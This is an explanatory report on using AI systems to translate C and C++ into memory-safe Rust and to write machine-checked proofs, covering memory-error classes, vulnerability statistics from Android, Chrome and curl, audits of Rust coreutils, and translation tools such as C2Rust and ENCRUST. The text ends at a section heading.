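# Using AI to rewrite software in memory-safe languages and to prove code correct

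## What does it mean to remove a whole class of vulnerabilities?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do what its owner never intended, such as hand over private data or run the attacker's instructions. Programmers repeat the same few mistakes, and security engineers group the resulting flaws by cause into vulnerability classes. The largest class in operating systems, browsers and network software is memory errors in C and C++ code, which make up around two thirds of the critical flaws by the usual estimates. AI systems can now work on this class by translating C and C++ programs into languages that exclude memory errors, and by writing proofs, which a computer then checks, that a program does what it should.

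Developers usually deal with vulnerabilities by finding and patching them one by one. To find them, they read each other's code, run static analysers (tools that look for suspicious patterns without running the program) and use fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash). Despite these methods, *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of memory-safety vulnerabilities has stayed roughly constant for over two decades. One bad line among several million can be enough for an attacker to take over a system, so defenders have to find every such line. Static analysers miss some errors and raise many false alarms, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) explains in *Software Memory Safety* (2023), and tools that watch a running program cover only the code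 that runs.

Other defences leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. For instance, operating systems shuffle the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Watson and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, because such schemes either depend on a secret that can leak or block only some known attack techniques.

Removing a class of vulnerabilities means changing the language, the tools or the interface so that nobody can write the flaw, or so that a program containing it fails to build. SQL injection, for example, happens when a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes that text. An interface that accepts commands only from the developer's own source code, and takes the visitor's text separately as data, prevents this mistake. Watson and colleagues report almost no remaining defects across more than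 100 systems whose interfaces are designed to prevent injection flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, applies the same approach to memory errors. Its *TRACTOR* programme, which aims to automate the translation of C into the language Rust, starts from the premise that bug-finding tools are not enough.

### How memory errors happen

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered bytes. A buffer is a stretch of memory that the program reserves for some data, and a pointer is a value that holds a memory address. Take a small C function that copies n bytes of an incoming message into a 16-byte buffer:

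```c
void store(const char *msg, size_t n) {
    char buf[16];
    memcpy(buf, msg, n);
    /* ... use buf ... */
}
```

The C compiler adds no check that n is at most 16. If a message arrives with n equal to 40, the copy overwrites the 24 bytes after the end of the buffer. This is an out-of-bounds write, or buffer overflow. C does not define what happens in this case, which programmers call undefined behaviour, so the compiled program may do anything. It may carry on with no visible fault, or crash at once. In the worst case described in Brown University's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of an interactive edition of the main Rust textbook, the program runs normally until somebody finds an input that wipes the company's data.

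How much an attacker gains depends on what lies beyond the buffer. Here the buffer sits on the stack, the part of memory where each function keeps its local variables, and close by there is usually a return address, the point at which the processor continues when the function ends. An attacker who controls both the message and n can write a new return address, and the processor then jumps to a place of the attacker's choosing. Modern systems make the simple version of this attack difficult, though not impossible. An out-of-bounds read is quieter. The program sends back bytes from beyond the buffer, and these may include passwords or keys. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was of this kind, and it survived two years of code review, as de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, points out. (De Moura created Lean, a language for writing programs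 and proofs.)

Two more errors come from freeing memory. A program can request a block of memory while it runs and free it, or give it back, when it has finished. A use after free happens when the program keeps using a pointer to the block after freeing it. Another part of the program may by then have received the same memory, and an attacker who can put their own data there controls what the program reads through the old pointer. A double free happens when the program frees the same block twice, which can corrupt the records of which memory is in use. The NSA also counts as memory safety errors the use of variables that were never given a value, and race conditions in which the result depends on which of two parts of a program reaches the same data first.

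C and C++ permit all this by design. They give programmers direct control over memory and leave the checks to them. A C pointer does not store the length of what it points to, so the compiled program often has no length to check an access against.

### Languages that exclude memory errors

A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Many popular languages provide memory safety, including Java, Python, Go and C#. These four rely on a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory no longer in use. Programmers do not free memory themselves, so they cannot free it too early or twice, and checks on every array access stop buffer overflows. However, the collector uses processor time and memory, and it may interrupt the program at a bad moment. Most business software can tolerate this, but operating-system kernels and device drivers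 often cannot.

Rust offers the same safety without a garbage collector, which is why it is the usual target for systems code. Watson and colleagues write that developers of low-level, performance-critical software had no memory-safe language until Rust became viable over the past decade. That is slightly overstated, since NSA also lists Ada as memory-safe. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for this class of vulnerabilities.

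Rust replaces the garbage collector with rules that the compiler checks before the program runs. *What Is Ownership?*, from the official Rust textbook, gives three of them. Each value has an owner, there is only one owner at a time, and when the owner goes out of scope (for example, when its function ends), the program frees the value. Suppose a variable *a* owns a piece of text and the programmer assigns *a* to *b*. If both variables then owned the text, the program would free it twice, an error called a double free. In Rust, the assignment moves ownership to *b*, and the compiler rejects any later use of *a*.

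Functions often need to use a value without taking ownership of it, so Rust lets them borrow it through a reference. Rust's *References* sets out two rules for this. A reference cannot outlive the thing it refers to, and a mutable reference, one that permits changes, cannot have an alias. Brown University's *References and Borrowing* summarizes these rules as the principle that a program should never share data and change it at the same time. To see why, suppose a program holds a reference to one element of a growable list and then appends another element. If the list has run out of room, the append moves everything to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, so the reference now points at freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts this program, but the Rust compiler rejects it because the append changes the list while the reference is still borrowing from it.

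Ownership and borrowing cost nothing at run time, but they cannot settle every question in advance. The compiler has no way of knowing how long the next message will be. In Rust the copying function looks like this:

```rust
fn store(msg: &[u8], n: usize) {
    let mut buf = [0u8; 16];
    buf[..n].copy_from_slice(&msg[..n]);
    // ... use buf ...
}
```

Both the buffer and the message carry their lengths, and the program compares n with those lengths before it copies anything. When n is 40, the check fails and the program panics. Brown University's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* explains that, by default, a panicking program prints an error message, cleans up and quits.

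The attacker has not read or overwritten anything, but a panic is still a crash. If the function belongs to a server, anyone who can send it a 17-byte message may be able to interrupt the service, which is itself a serious vulnerability in some systems.

### Unsafe blocks and calls into other languages

The rules so far describe safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rejects programs that could break memory safety. These rules also exclude some harmless programs. Brown University's *Unsafe Rust* gives the example of a function that splits a list at a given position and returns a mutable reference to each half. This is safe because the halves do not overlap, but the compiler treats the references as two mutable borrows of the same list and rejects the code. The programmer can instead use an unsafe block, a marked section of code where the programmer rather than the compiler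 is responsible for memory safety. The block allows five extra operations, including following a raw pointer, which is a C-style pointer without Rust's safety guarantees. Rust's other checks still apply inside the block.

Programmers should ideally wrap a small unsafe block in a function that nobody can misuse. The splitting function first checks that the position lies within the list, and only then runs its unsafe part, so code that calls it needs no unsafe block. Rust programmers call unsafe code sound if no safe code can use it to cause undefined behaviour. Checking that a block is sound relies mostly on human review. Watson and colleagues say this reduces assurance, because Rust's own standard library contains unsafe blocks and larger projects can hardly avoid them. Reviewers also lack a complete definition of undefined behaviour, since Rust's official list, *Behavior considered undefined*,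 comes with a warning that it is incomplete and that the exact rules on aliasing are undecided.

*The Memory Safety Continuum*, from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, notes that calls into C are a major use of unsafe blocks. These calls cross the foreign-function boundary, where code in one language calls code in another, and the Rust compiler cannot check what the C code does. This matters a good deal for translation because a large program is often moved piece by piece and spends a long time partly in C and partly in Rust. Undefined behaviour in the C code can also corrupt the Rust code, so translating part of a program reduces the number of places where an error can start but does not provide a useful partial guarantee.

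### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification goes further than a language's built-in rules by proving mathematically that a program meets a specification for every possible input. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. De Moura says that testing gives confidence, while a proof gives a guarantee. For example, testing the copying function with n equal to 5 covers only that value.

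For the copying function, a useful specification begins with a precondition, a requirement that every caller has to meet: n ≤ 16. (A full version would also require the message to contain at least n bytes.) The verification tool then generates proof obligations, the many small statements that together make up the proof. One of them concerns the inside of the function. For every position i that the copy writes to,

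0 ≤ i < n and n ≤ 16 together imply i < 16,

which is plainly true. The other obligations arise wherever the program calls the function, because each caller must show that the n it passes is at most 16. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, the guide to a version of Ada built for verification, describes the same arrangement for any function that expects its input in a certain range.

A caller that always passes 8 meets the obligation. If a caller takes n from a length byte in a network message, n can be anything from 0 to 255, so the proof fails until the programmer adds a test that rejects messages with n > 16. With that test in place, the function can neither overflow nor panic. The run-time check that would have caused the panic is then redundant, and AdaCore notes that developers can compile a program without such checks once they have the proof.

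A proof can fail even when the code is correct. Automatic provers sometimes fail to prove true statements, especially ones about division or floating-point numbers. For loops, someone often has to supply an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. This work has made verification expensive, but AI models can now do much of it.

A proof written by a model can be trusted because a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows. De Moura argues for a checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. The checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold. The trusted base also includes the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the model of the hardware, and any automatic prover whose verdict the tool accepts without a separate check. A proof shows only that code meets its specification,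 so it can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. It can expose some mistakes in the specification. If the programmer had written n ≤ 61 by mistake, for example, the obligation inside the function would have failed.

### A ladder of guarantees

People can mean any of four things when they call a program "safe" or "verified". In the last row of the table, the program reuses the buffer for each new message.

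| Guarantee | What it excludes | For the 16-byte buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Access to memory the program has no right to use | If n is 40, the program panics and overwrites nothing |
| Absence of run-time errors | Panics, division by zero and similar failures | Every caller passes an n of at most 16 |
| Functional correctness | Results that differ from the specification | The first n bytes of the buffer match the message |
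| Security properties, such as secrecy | Leaks and other specific harms | Bytes left over from an earlier message never reach another user |

Secrecy needs its own statement because a program can leak data without crashing or touching memory that isn't its own. For example, a program could correctly copy a 5-byte message into a 16-byte buffer and then send the whole buffer, including 11 bytes left over from someone else's message. De Moura describes a subtler case, in which an encryption library passes every test but takes a different path depending on the bits of the secret key, so an attacker can learn about the key by measuring how long the library takes to run.

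The steps are not strictly cumulative. Watson and colleagues point out that a proof of functional correctness implies memory safety but not secrecy, and a team can prove one important security property without specifying everything else the program does. AdaCore's scale runs from stone through bronze, silver and gold to platinum. Silver means the absence of run-time errors (except running out of memory), gold covers such proofs of selected key properties, and platinum means full functional correctness. AdaCore recommends silver as the default for critical software and describes platinum as rare and usually limited to small parts of an application.

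Many vulnerabilities have nothing to do with memory or crashes. An example from Brown University is a web service with a command that deletes the production database and no check on who sends it. Even if the service is memory-safe and free of run-time errors, an attacker can destroy the data with a single request. Only a specification of who may delete the database would expose the missing check. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal by the US think tank IFP to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust, concedes that attackers would shift to other weaknesses as memory errors became scarce.

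### Two routes

One route is to translate the program into a safe language while keeping its behaviour. Nobody has to write a specification to gain memory safety this way, because the language's rules apply to every program. DARPA asks for Rust of the standard that a skilled developer would write. This standard matters because a translation that wraps each C pointer in an unsafe block still compiles but keeps the old errors. The new program may also behave differently from the old one, so someone has to check.

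The other route is to prove the existing code correct. Watson and colleagues list several tools that verify C source directly, including CBMC, Frama-C and VeriFast. The best-known result is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. The program stays the same, so there is no new behaviour to compare with the old. But somebody must write the specifications, and the proof must show that each operation avoids C's undefined behaviour. This can be hard for old code, because most C programmers did not write with proof in mind, as the developers of seL4 did.

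In early 2025 Watson and colleagues judged that formal methods could give very high assurance at very substantial cost, and that Rust gave somewhat less assurance for much less money. Most of the cost of either approach is skilled labour, which AI systems now supply. The two approaches can also be combined. Once a program is in safe Rust, the compiler has already checked most of its memory safety, so anyone who later proves the program correct can concentrate on what it is supposed to do. For this reason, IFP recommends Rust as an intermediate step towards verification.

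## What share of real vulnerabilities would disappear?

The usual answer is 70%, which comes from two counts, one by Microsoft and one by Google's Chrome team. Each count covers specific code over specific years.

The first figure came from Microsoft, whose engineer Matt Miller presented an analysis of the company's patched flaws at a security conference in February 2019. About 70% of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigns a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) each year are memory errors. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated the result that July. The data went back at least 12 years, according to *memory safety issues are still the leading source of security vulnerabilities*, a page from GrammaTech, which sells code-analysis tools. The share hardly changed in that time, and Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming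 language* (2019) concludes that tools and training were not preventing these errors.

The Chrome count dates from May 2020, when Fudzilla reported it in *Chrome's security bugs are memory safety problems* (2020). *Memory safety*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, covers 912 security bugs since 2015 that were rated high or critical and affected the stable version, which most people run. Around 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

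So the 70% is a share of the flaws found before mid-2020 in large products written mostly in C and C++, not of all software vulnerabilities. A web service written in Python, for example, has almost no memory errors to remove. The figure also doesn't measure harm, and memory errors probably account for a larger share of the harm than of the flaws. ITPro's *Inside Google’s “promising and pragmatic” approach* cites a Google estimate that memory errors make up 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits, attacks that begin before a fix exists.

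### Android since 2019

Android is the best test of what happens when developers of a large C and C++ project start writing new code in memory-safe languages. Android's developers began doing this where they could around 2019, at first mostly in Java and Kotlin and later also in Rust. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). In 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time, according to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025), also from Google.

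The yearly count of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, a security company's site, which cites Android's security bulletins, the regular lists of fixes. Google mentions a slight rise in 2023, when the number of reports of all kinds was unusually high. By September 2024, it had counted 27 for that year and projected 36 for the full year.

Dividing the number of memory errors by their share of all vulnerabilities gives a total of roughly 290 vulnerabilities in 2019 and 150 in 2024, assuming both sets of figures cover the same flaws. By this estimate, memory errors fell by more than four fifths, while all other flaws rose from about 70 to about 115. Android became safer overall, but the shift to memory-safe languages did not visibly reduce other kinds of flaws.

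Vander Stoep also compares memory-safety vulnerabilities per line of code. Google has found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, and people have had far longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if Google had missed five more such flaws in its Rust, the C and C++ rate would still be more than 800 times as high.

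Google doesn't appear to have published the share of Android vulnerabilities that were memory errors in 2026. Its monthly totals for all vulnerabilities have become erratic. *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (窓の杜, 2026), a report on a Japanese software news site, lists 180 fixes in September and 25 in October. *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 216 in November. Because these totals include every kind of flaw, they don't show whether memory errors are still declining.

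### Why vulnerabilities thin out as code ages

Android's code was still mostly in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Its developers had mainly switched to memory-safe languages for new code rather than rewriting old code, and Google attributes most of the fall in memory-safety vulnerabilities to that switch.

The explanation rests on how long vulnerabilities last. Google argues that their lifetimes, from the day a developer writes the flaw to the day somebody fixes it, follow an exponential distribution. If the average lifetime is τ years, the fraction of flaws still present after t years is

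e^(−t/τ).

Google's simulation of a codebase like Android uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. If such a codebase holds 1,000 memory errors and its developers stop adding new ones, about 370 remain after 2.5 years and about 135 after five. New code therefore has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) measured longer lifetimes across open-source projects, which reduce the ratio to 3.4. It also found that most vulnerabilities sit in new or recently changed code.

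The simulated developers take ten years to move new work to memory-safe languages, and the amount of unsafe code keeps growing for part of that time. The number of memory errors drops anyway, because old flaws disappear faster than developers add new ones.

Android's annual count of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 to 36 in five years, a factor of 6.2. The formula gives a similar factor, 7.4, for a project that stopped writing unsafe code altogether in 2019, but Android kept writing it. Vander Stoep's chart of Google's own additions shows far more new C++ than new Rust until 2022, and Rust pulled slightly ahead only in 2025. Something else must have helped reduce the count. Google agrees, and suggests that its parallel work on making the existing C and C++ safer contributed.

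### Is old code worth rewriting?

Google concludes that there is no need to throw away or rewrite all existing memory-unsafe code. Rewriting code brings less benefit as the code gets older, so Google recommends making it easier to use Rust and C++ together instead.

The same curve supports another argument against rewriting. A rewritten program is new code, so even if it has no memory errors, its developers can make new mistakes of every other kind. They also discard a program in which users and testers have already found many such mistakes.

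But an average over millions of lines is a poor guide to any one component. An attacker needs only one flaw in code that hostile data can reach, and some old code is exposed in this way. Google makes exceptions for such code. Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with memory-safe Rust versions, Vander Stoep writes. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) describes how Google added a Rust component to the modem's old C and C++ software after its own researchers had shown that they could take over Pixel phone modems across the internet. Google left the rest of the modem software in place.

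AI bug-finding casts more doubt on the age argument. The lifetimes in the formula come from flaws that somebody found. If people mostly examine recent changes, old code will seem clean partly because few people check it, and AI systems can now search it cheaply. The autumn bulletins may be an early sign of this. Android's November total alone was larger than the rough total for all of 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

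The evidence so far doesn't settle how many of the newly found vulnerabilities are in old code. Two results on flaws found by AI don't cover the code's age. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that these flaws more often let an attacker run code remotely. But the security company VulnCheck found that attackers were no more likely to exploit them in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*.

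If AI systems find many old flaws and developers fix them, the average lifetime of a flaw gets shorter and old C code improves faster than before. The case for rewriting grows only if fixes can't keep up, or if attackers search the same code first. Google's advice dates from 2024, when a rewrite took years of skilled labour. A small benefit can justify a rewrite if it takes little enough labour.

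### curl and the 17% figure

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, gives a much lower figure. Curl is a tool and library written in C that many other programs rely on to transfer data over the internet. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, a response to two recent AI-made Rust versions of curl, Stenberg (2026) judges that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 (17.3%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November.

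Stenberg opposes rewrites and did the sorting himself, while Google's team has argued for Rust for years. Both have a stake in the answer. But the gap between 17% and 70% is too large for bias alone, and the counts don't measure the same thing:

| Code | Flaws in the count | Period | Share from memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products | Those with a CVE | 12 years or more, up to 2019 | About 70% |
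| Chrome | High and critical, stable version | 2015 to 2020 | About 70% |
| Android | Those in its security bulletins | 2019, then 2025 | 76%, then below 20% |
| curl | All confirmed vulnerabilities | 2026, to mid-November | 17.3% |

Memory errors tend to be more serious than other flaws, as Google points out, so they make up a larger share of a count that excludes minor flaws. Chrome's count leaves out minor flaws, while Stenberg's includes them.

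The kind of program matters at least as much. A browser runs scripts written by strangers, and those scripts can change or destroy the objects the browser is working on. In one case Microsoft describes, its Edge browser took a pointer to a buffer that belonged to a script's object, then carried out a step that could run more of the script. The script could destroy the buffer during that step, and Edge would go on to use the old pointer. Microsoft considers it nearly impossible to prove that such errors won't recur in a program as complex as a browser. curl doesn't run scripts. Much of its work is making decisions about protocols, such as which server may receive a password, and a wrong decision of that kind can create a vulnerability in any language.

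The share for an operating-system kernel is probably closer to the browser's. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, thinks Rust would have caught 80% of the kernel's past CVEs, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026). His figure is an estimate from a talk, not a count. Linus Torvalds said at the same event that Rust fixes a few easy bugs but not the logic errors.

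A program's age and testing also matter. curl is 30 years old and has thousands of test cases. Tests and fuzzing are good at exposing memory errors, because an out-of-bounds access often causes a crash, which is clearly a bug. If curl sends a password to the wrong server, a tool can't detect the mistake unless somebody has specified which server is right. Years of testing may therefore remove a C program's memory errors before its other bugs.

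Android and curl now have similarly low shares, but Android's fell over years of moving new code to safe languages, while curl is still written entirely in C. curl's 14 memory errors in less than a year are a fair number for a program of its size. Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C in the code that one of the rewrites converted, which gives about 76 memory errors per million lines. Android's Rust code has had 0.2 per million lines in its whole history. The comparison is loose because the severity thresholds differ, but a project with a low share can still gain a good deal from moving to a safe language.

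### What is left in Rust code

There is now evidence of which flaws remain after software moves to Rust. The Linux distribution Ubuntu has replaced its core utilities (the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files) with a Rust version from the uutils project. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, first reviewed the code itself. That review raised serious concerns, according to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, so Canonical hired the security firm Zellic to audit the code.

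Zellic found 113 issues in the Rust coreutils, 44 of which received CVEs (Funk, 2026, *uutils coreutils CVEs*). The first round alone produced 73 findings, seven of them critical (Coopersmith, 2026, *Security audit of rust-coreutils*). Botmonster Tech reports that none of the issues was a memory error. The older C version still has memory errors. Ubuntu's *USN-8697-1* describes an out-of-bounds read in the C version's `uniq` command that affected only the 2026 release, which suggests a recent change introduced it.

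The other evidence comes from a search, assisted by AI agents, through popular Rust packages and some larger programs that use them. Sergei G (2026) reported the results in *rust-in-peace*, posted in August to oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security. He confirmed 63 findings, including two in Chromium's image processing and six in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, by running attacks against the real code. He sent 71 reports to maintainers, who had merged or otherwise resolved 33 by the time he posted. He discarded or downgraded candidates without a working demonstration, so few of the 63 are likely to be false alarms. However, the packages are not a random sample and he gives no count for each kind of flaw, so we can't estimate from the results how common any kind is.

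Between them, the two audits turned up four sorts of problem.

Panics are a direct result of Rust's run-time checks. Sergei G found inputs that made programs panic, and others that made an algorithm so slow that the program effectively stopped working. Both kinds of input can interrupt a service, but neither gives an attacker access to memory. The faulty package is often two or three dependencies below the program people use, so users get a fix only after every package in between has updated.

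Logic errors account for much of what Zellic found. Users could bypass the guard that stops the Rust `rm` from deleting the entire file system. The Rust `kill` treated the argument in `kill -1` as every process the user could reach, so a typo could end them all. Snyk, a vulnerability database, lists a flaw in the Rust `ln`, the command that creates links. In some uses it refused file names that were not valid UTF-8 text, whereas the C version accepts any bytes. In all three cases, the new program behaves differently from the one it replaces or fails to enforce a rule its users rely on. Rust's compiler does not check what `rm` is supposed to refuse. Endler notes in *44 CVEs in uutils* that experienced developers wrote this code and that neither the compiler's borrowing rules nor the usual Rust checking tools caught any of the 44 flaws.

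Rust doesn't prevent file-system races. Suppose an administrator runs `rm` on a directory. The program checks that the path is an ordinary directory, and then deletes the contents. If an attacker replaces the directory with a link to another one between those two steps, `rm` deletes the wrong files with the administrator's rights. Rust's rule against sharing data while changing it applies to the program's own memory, and the compiler can't stop other programs from changing the file system. The usual remedy is to open the directory once and do everything through that open handle, without looking up the path again. Eight such races were still open before Ubuntu's spring release in 2026, and Canonical kept the C versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` for that release. It switched to the Rust versions in the autumn release.

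Of the four flaws, only faults in unsafe blocks can bring memory errors back. Sergei G found integer truncation that reached unsafe code. For example, a program reads a length of 4,294,967,312 and stores it in a 32-bit number, which cuts it to 16. The program reserves 16 bytes, and an unsafe block then copies data using the original length. The truncation happens in safe code, where it looks harmless. Android's one potential vulnerability in Rust was also a buffer overflow in unsafe code, in a library that decodes images. Google caught it before release, and Android's memory allocator, which puts inaccessible memory around large blocks, would have turned the overflow into a crash.

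About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the density of Android's C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory errors, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the record is so good. He suggests it's partly because most of Rust's checks still apply inside the blocks, developers wrap the blocks in small safe interfaces, and reviewers examine them more closely. A program converted line by line from C lacks those safe interfaces and that close review, and may need unsafe blocks almost everywhere.

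## How does a machine translate C into safe Rust?

A line-by-line conversion ends up full of unsafe blocks because a C pointer holds only an address. To write safe Rust, a translator must also state how many elements lie at that address, which part of the program frees them, and which other parts may change them. C code rarely states this, so the translator has to infer it from how the program uses each pointer. *&INATOR* (Chen, Coughlin and Bond, 2026) lists six plausible Rust types for a single C pointer parameter, and a wrong choice can break code in distant parts of the program.

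Take a C function that sets every element of an array to the same value:

```c
void fill(int *a, size_t n, int v) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = v;
}
```

Nothing in the first line connects n with a. The loop suggests that n is the number of elements, and the function's callers can confirm it. The function writes to the array, so it needs a mutable reference. It neither frees the array nor keeps the pointer, so borrowing is enough. In Rust, the pointer and the length become a slice, a reference that carries its own length:

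```rust
fn fill(a: &mut [i32], v: i32) {
    for x in a { *x = v; }
}
```

The callers have to change too. The C call `fill(buf + 4, 12, 0)` becomes `fill(&mut buf[4..16], 0)`. If `buf` has only ten elements, the Rust program panics where the C program would have written past the end.

A doubly linked list is harder. Each node points to the one before it and the one after it:

```c
struct Node { int value; struct Node *prev, *next; };
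```

In a doubly linked list of three nodes A, B and C, both A and C point to B, but Rust allows B only one owner. If A owns B, C can only borrow it, and the program can't change B while that borrow lasts. A list built this way would be almost impossible to edit, so the translator has to redesign it.

One option is to keep all the nodes in a growable array and replace the pointers with positions in that array:

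```rust
struct Node { value: i32, prev: Option<usize>, next: Option<usize> }
struct List { nodes: Vec<Node>, head: Option<usize> }
```

The array owns every node, and a link is a number that any part of the program may copy. This gives up some protection. If the program removes B and reuses its slot for a new node, an old link to B now leads to the new node. The same mistake in C would be a use after free. In Rust, the program reads the wrong node, but the read stays inside the array, so the memory error has become a logic error.

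The other common option is reference counting. Rust's `Rc` type lets several owners share a value and frees it when the last owner is gone, while `RefCell` moves the borrowing check to run time. Each access then takes a little longer, and the program panics if two parts of it borrow the same node in conflicting ways. The backward links must be weak references, which don't count as owners. Otherwise A and B would own each other and the program would never free them.

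### Translation by rule

C2Rust, a tool from the companies Immunant and Galois, translates C by fixed rules and uses no AI. It turns every C pointer into a raw pointer and keeps the structure of the original. Its version of `fill` would still take an address and a separate n, and write past the end of the array if n were too large. In an example from *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), C2Rust translates a "hello world" program into 11 lines that call C's own printing function from unsafe code. A Rust developer would need three lines.

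In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) ran C2Rust on 24 programs from CRUST-Bench, a collection of 100 C projects with handwritten Rust interfaces and tests. On average, 69.6% of the lines in the translations that compiled were unsafe.

The advantage of translating by rule should be that the new program behaves like the old one, but the evidence is mixed. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested C2Rust's versions of 15 programs, and all of them passed every test. The programs came from benchmarks that earlier researchers had used to improve C2Rust's output, which probably favours the tool. In Farrukh and colleagues' comparison, only 15 of the 24 translations compiled and only five passed their tests, mostly because of crashes. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) tested C2Rust on six larger programs.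 Four passed every test, one failed three of 187, and one failed all 154 because C2Rust mishandles structures of variable length.

### What static analysis can add

Before language models were good enough, researchers tried to make C2Rust's output safer with static analysis. Laertes (2021) replaces raw pointers with references and uses the Rust compiler's error messages to revise these replacements until the program compiles. It does not change any pointer that the program does arithmetic on or casts to another type. Crown (2023) expresses ownership as logical constraints and uses a solver to find which pointers own their data.

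Aliasing limits both tools. Suppose a C function `add(dst, src, n)` adds each element of `src` to the matching element of `dst`. The natural Rust version borrows `dst` mutably and `src` immutably. But a caller may write `add(a, a, n)` to double every element of `a`. C allows this, but the Rust compiler rejects it because the two references point to the same memory. If even one such call exists, the translator must change either the function or the caller, and a tool that can't rule out such a call has to keep the raw pointers.

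Laertes's developers examined this obstacle in a 2023 paper on aliasing limits. Chen and colleagues report that Laertes can't make many raw pointers safe, even with heavy pointer analysis. Wang and colleagues had to switch off part of Crown's analysis to run it on their six programs, but it did somewhat better, removing about a third of the raw pointer declarations. The linked list needs its data structure redesigned, and neither tool does that.

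### A language-model pipeline, step by step

When DARPA (2024) announced its translation programme TRACTOR, programme manager Dan Wallach said that anyone could already paste C into a chatbot and ask for safe Rust, and that the result was often very good, but not always. Whole programs are harder because they can be too long for one request and models leave work out. When Farrukh and colleagues gave a coding agent the whole job at once, its translations compiled and passed their tests but covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases.

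Research systems therefore put the model inside a conventional program that selects what to translate next and checks each result. Sim and colleagues' ENCRUST, for example, starts from C2Rust's output, which already runs, and replaces the unsafe code one function at a time. The translated program has to compile and pass its tests after every replacement.

ENCRUST first maps which functions call which. It then starts translating with functions that call no others, so that when the model reaches a function that does call others, those usually have safe interfaces already.

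For each data structure that contains raw pointers, the model next writes a safe counterpart and code to convert between the two. The original stays in place because untranslated functions still use it. The conversion must copy data and never take ownership of it. If the safe version took ownership of a string, Rust would free that string at the end of the function, and an untranslated function could then read the freed memory, a use-after-free bug that the C program never had. ENCRUST's instructions to the model forbid taking ownership, but only the tests enforce that rule.

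The model then writes each function as a pair. For `fill`, the pair would look like this:

```rust
fn fill_safe(a: &mut [i32], v: i32) {
    for x in a { *x = v; }
}

unsafe extern "C" fn fill(a: *mut i32, n: usize, v: i32) {
    let a = std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(a, n);
    fill_safe(a, v)
}
```

The second function is a wrapper with the old name and parameters, so untranslated callers work as before. ENCRUST compiles the program, runs the tests and sends any error back to the model, which gets five attempts. If all five fail, ENCRUST restores the unsafe version and moves on.

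After processing every function, ENCRUST tries to delete the wrappers and make callers use the safe functions directly. This worked for 1,210 of 1,514 pairs. Some unsafe code remains, because a caller that still holds a raw pointer now has to convert it.

An AI agent handles what is left. Much of it involves global variables, which can't be fixed one function at a time because any function can change them. The agent can search, edit, compile and test the whole program, and gets up to 40 rounds per task. In one case, it turned a global counter of printed lines into an atomic integer, a type that several parts of a program can change safely. It completed 790 of its 1,133 tasks.

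Sim and colleagues ran ENCRUST with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 15 programs totalling 197,706 lines of C. More than half of those lines are in one program, the image optimiser optipng. About 96% of the functions had a translation that compiled, and every program passed all its tests. The number of unsafe lines fell by 38%, from 138,169 to 85,914, so most of the unsafe code remained.

ENCRUST discards any change that fails a test, so its perfect test score was almost guaranteed. The tests also reach only 945 of the 2,366 functions, and nobody has checked that the translations of the other 60% behave like the originals.

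### Working out the interfaces by analysis

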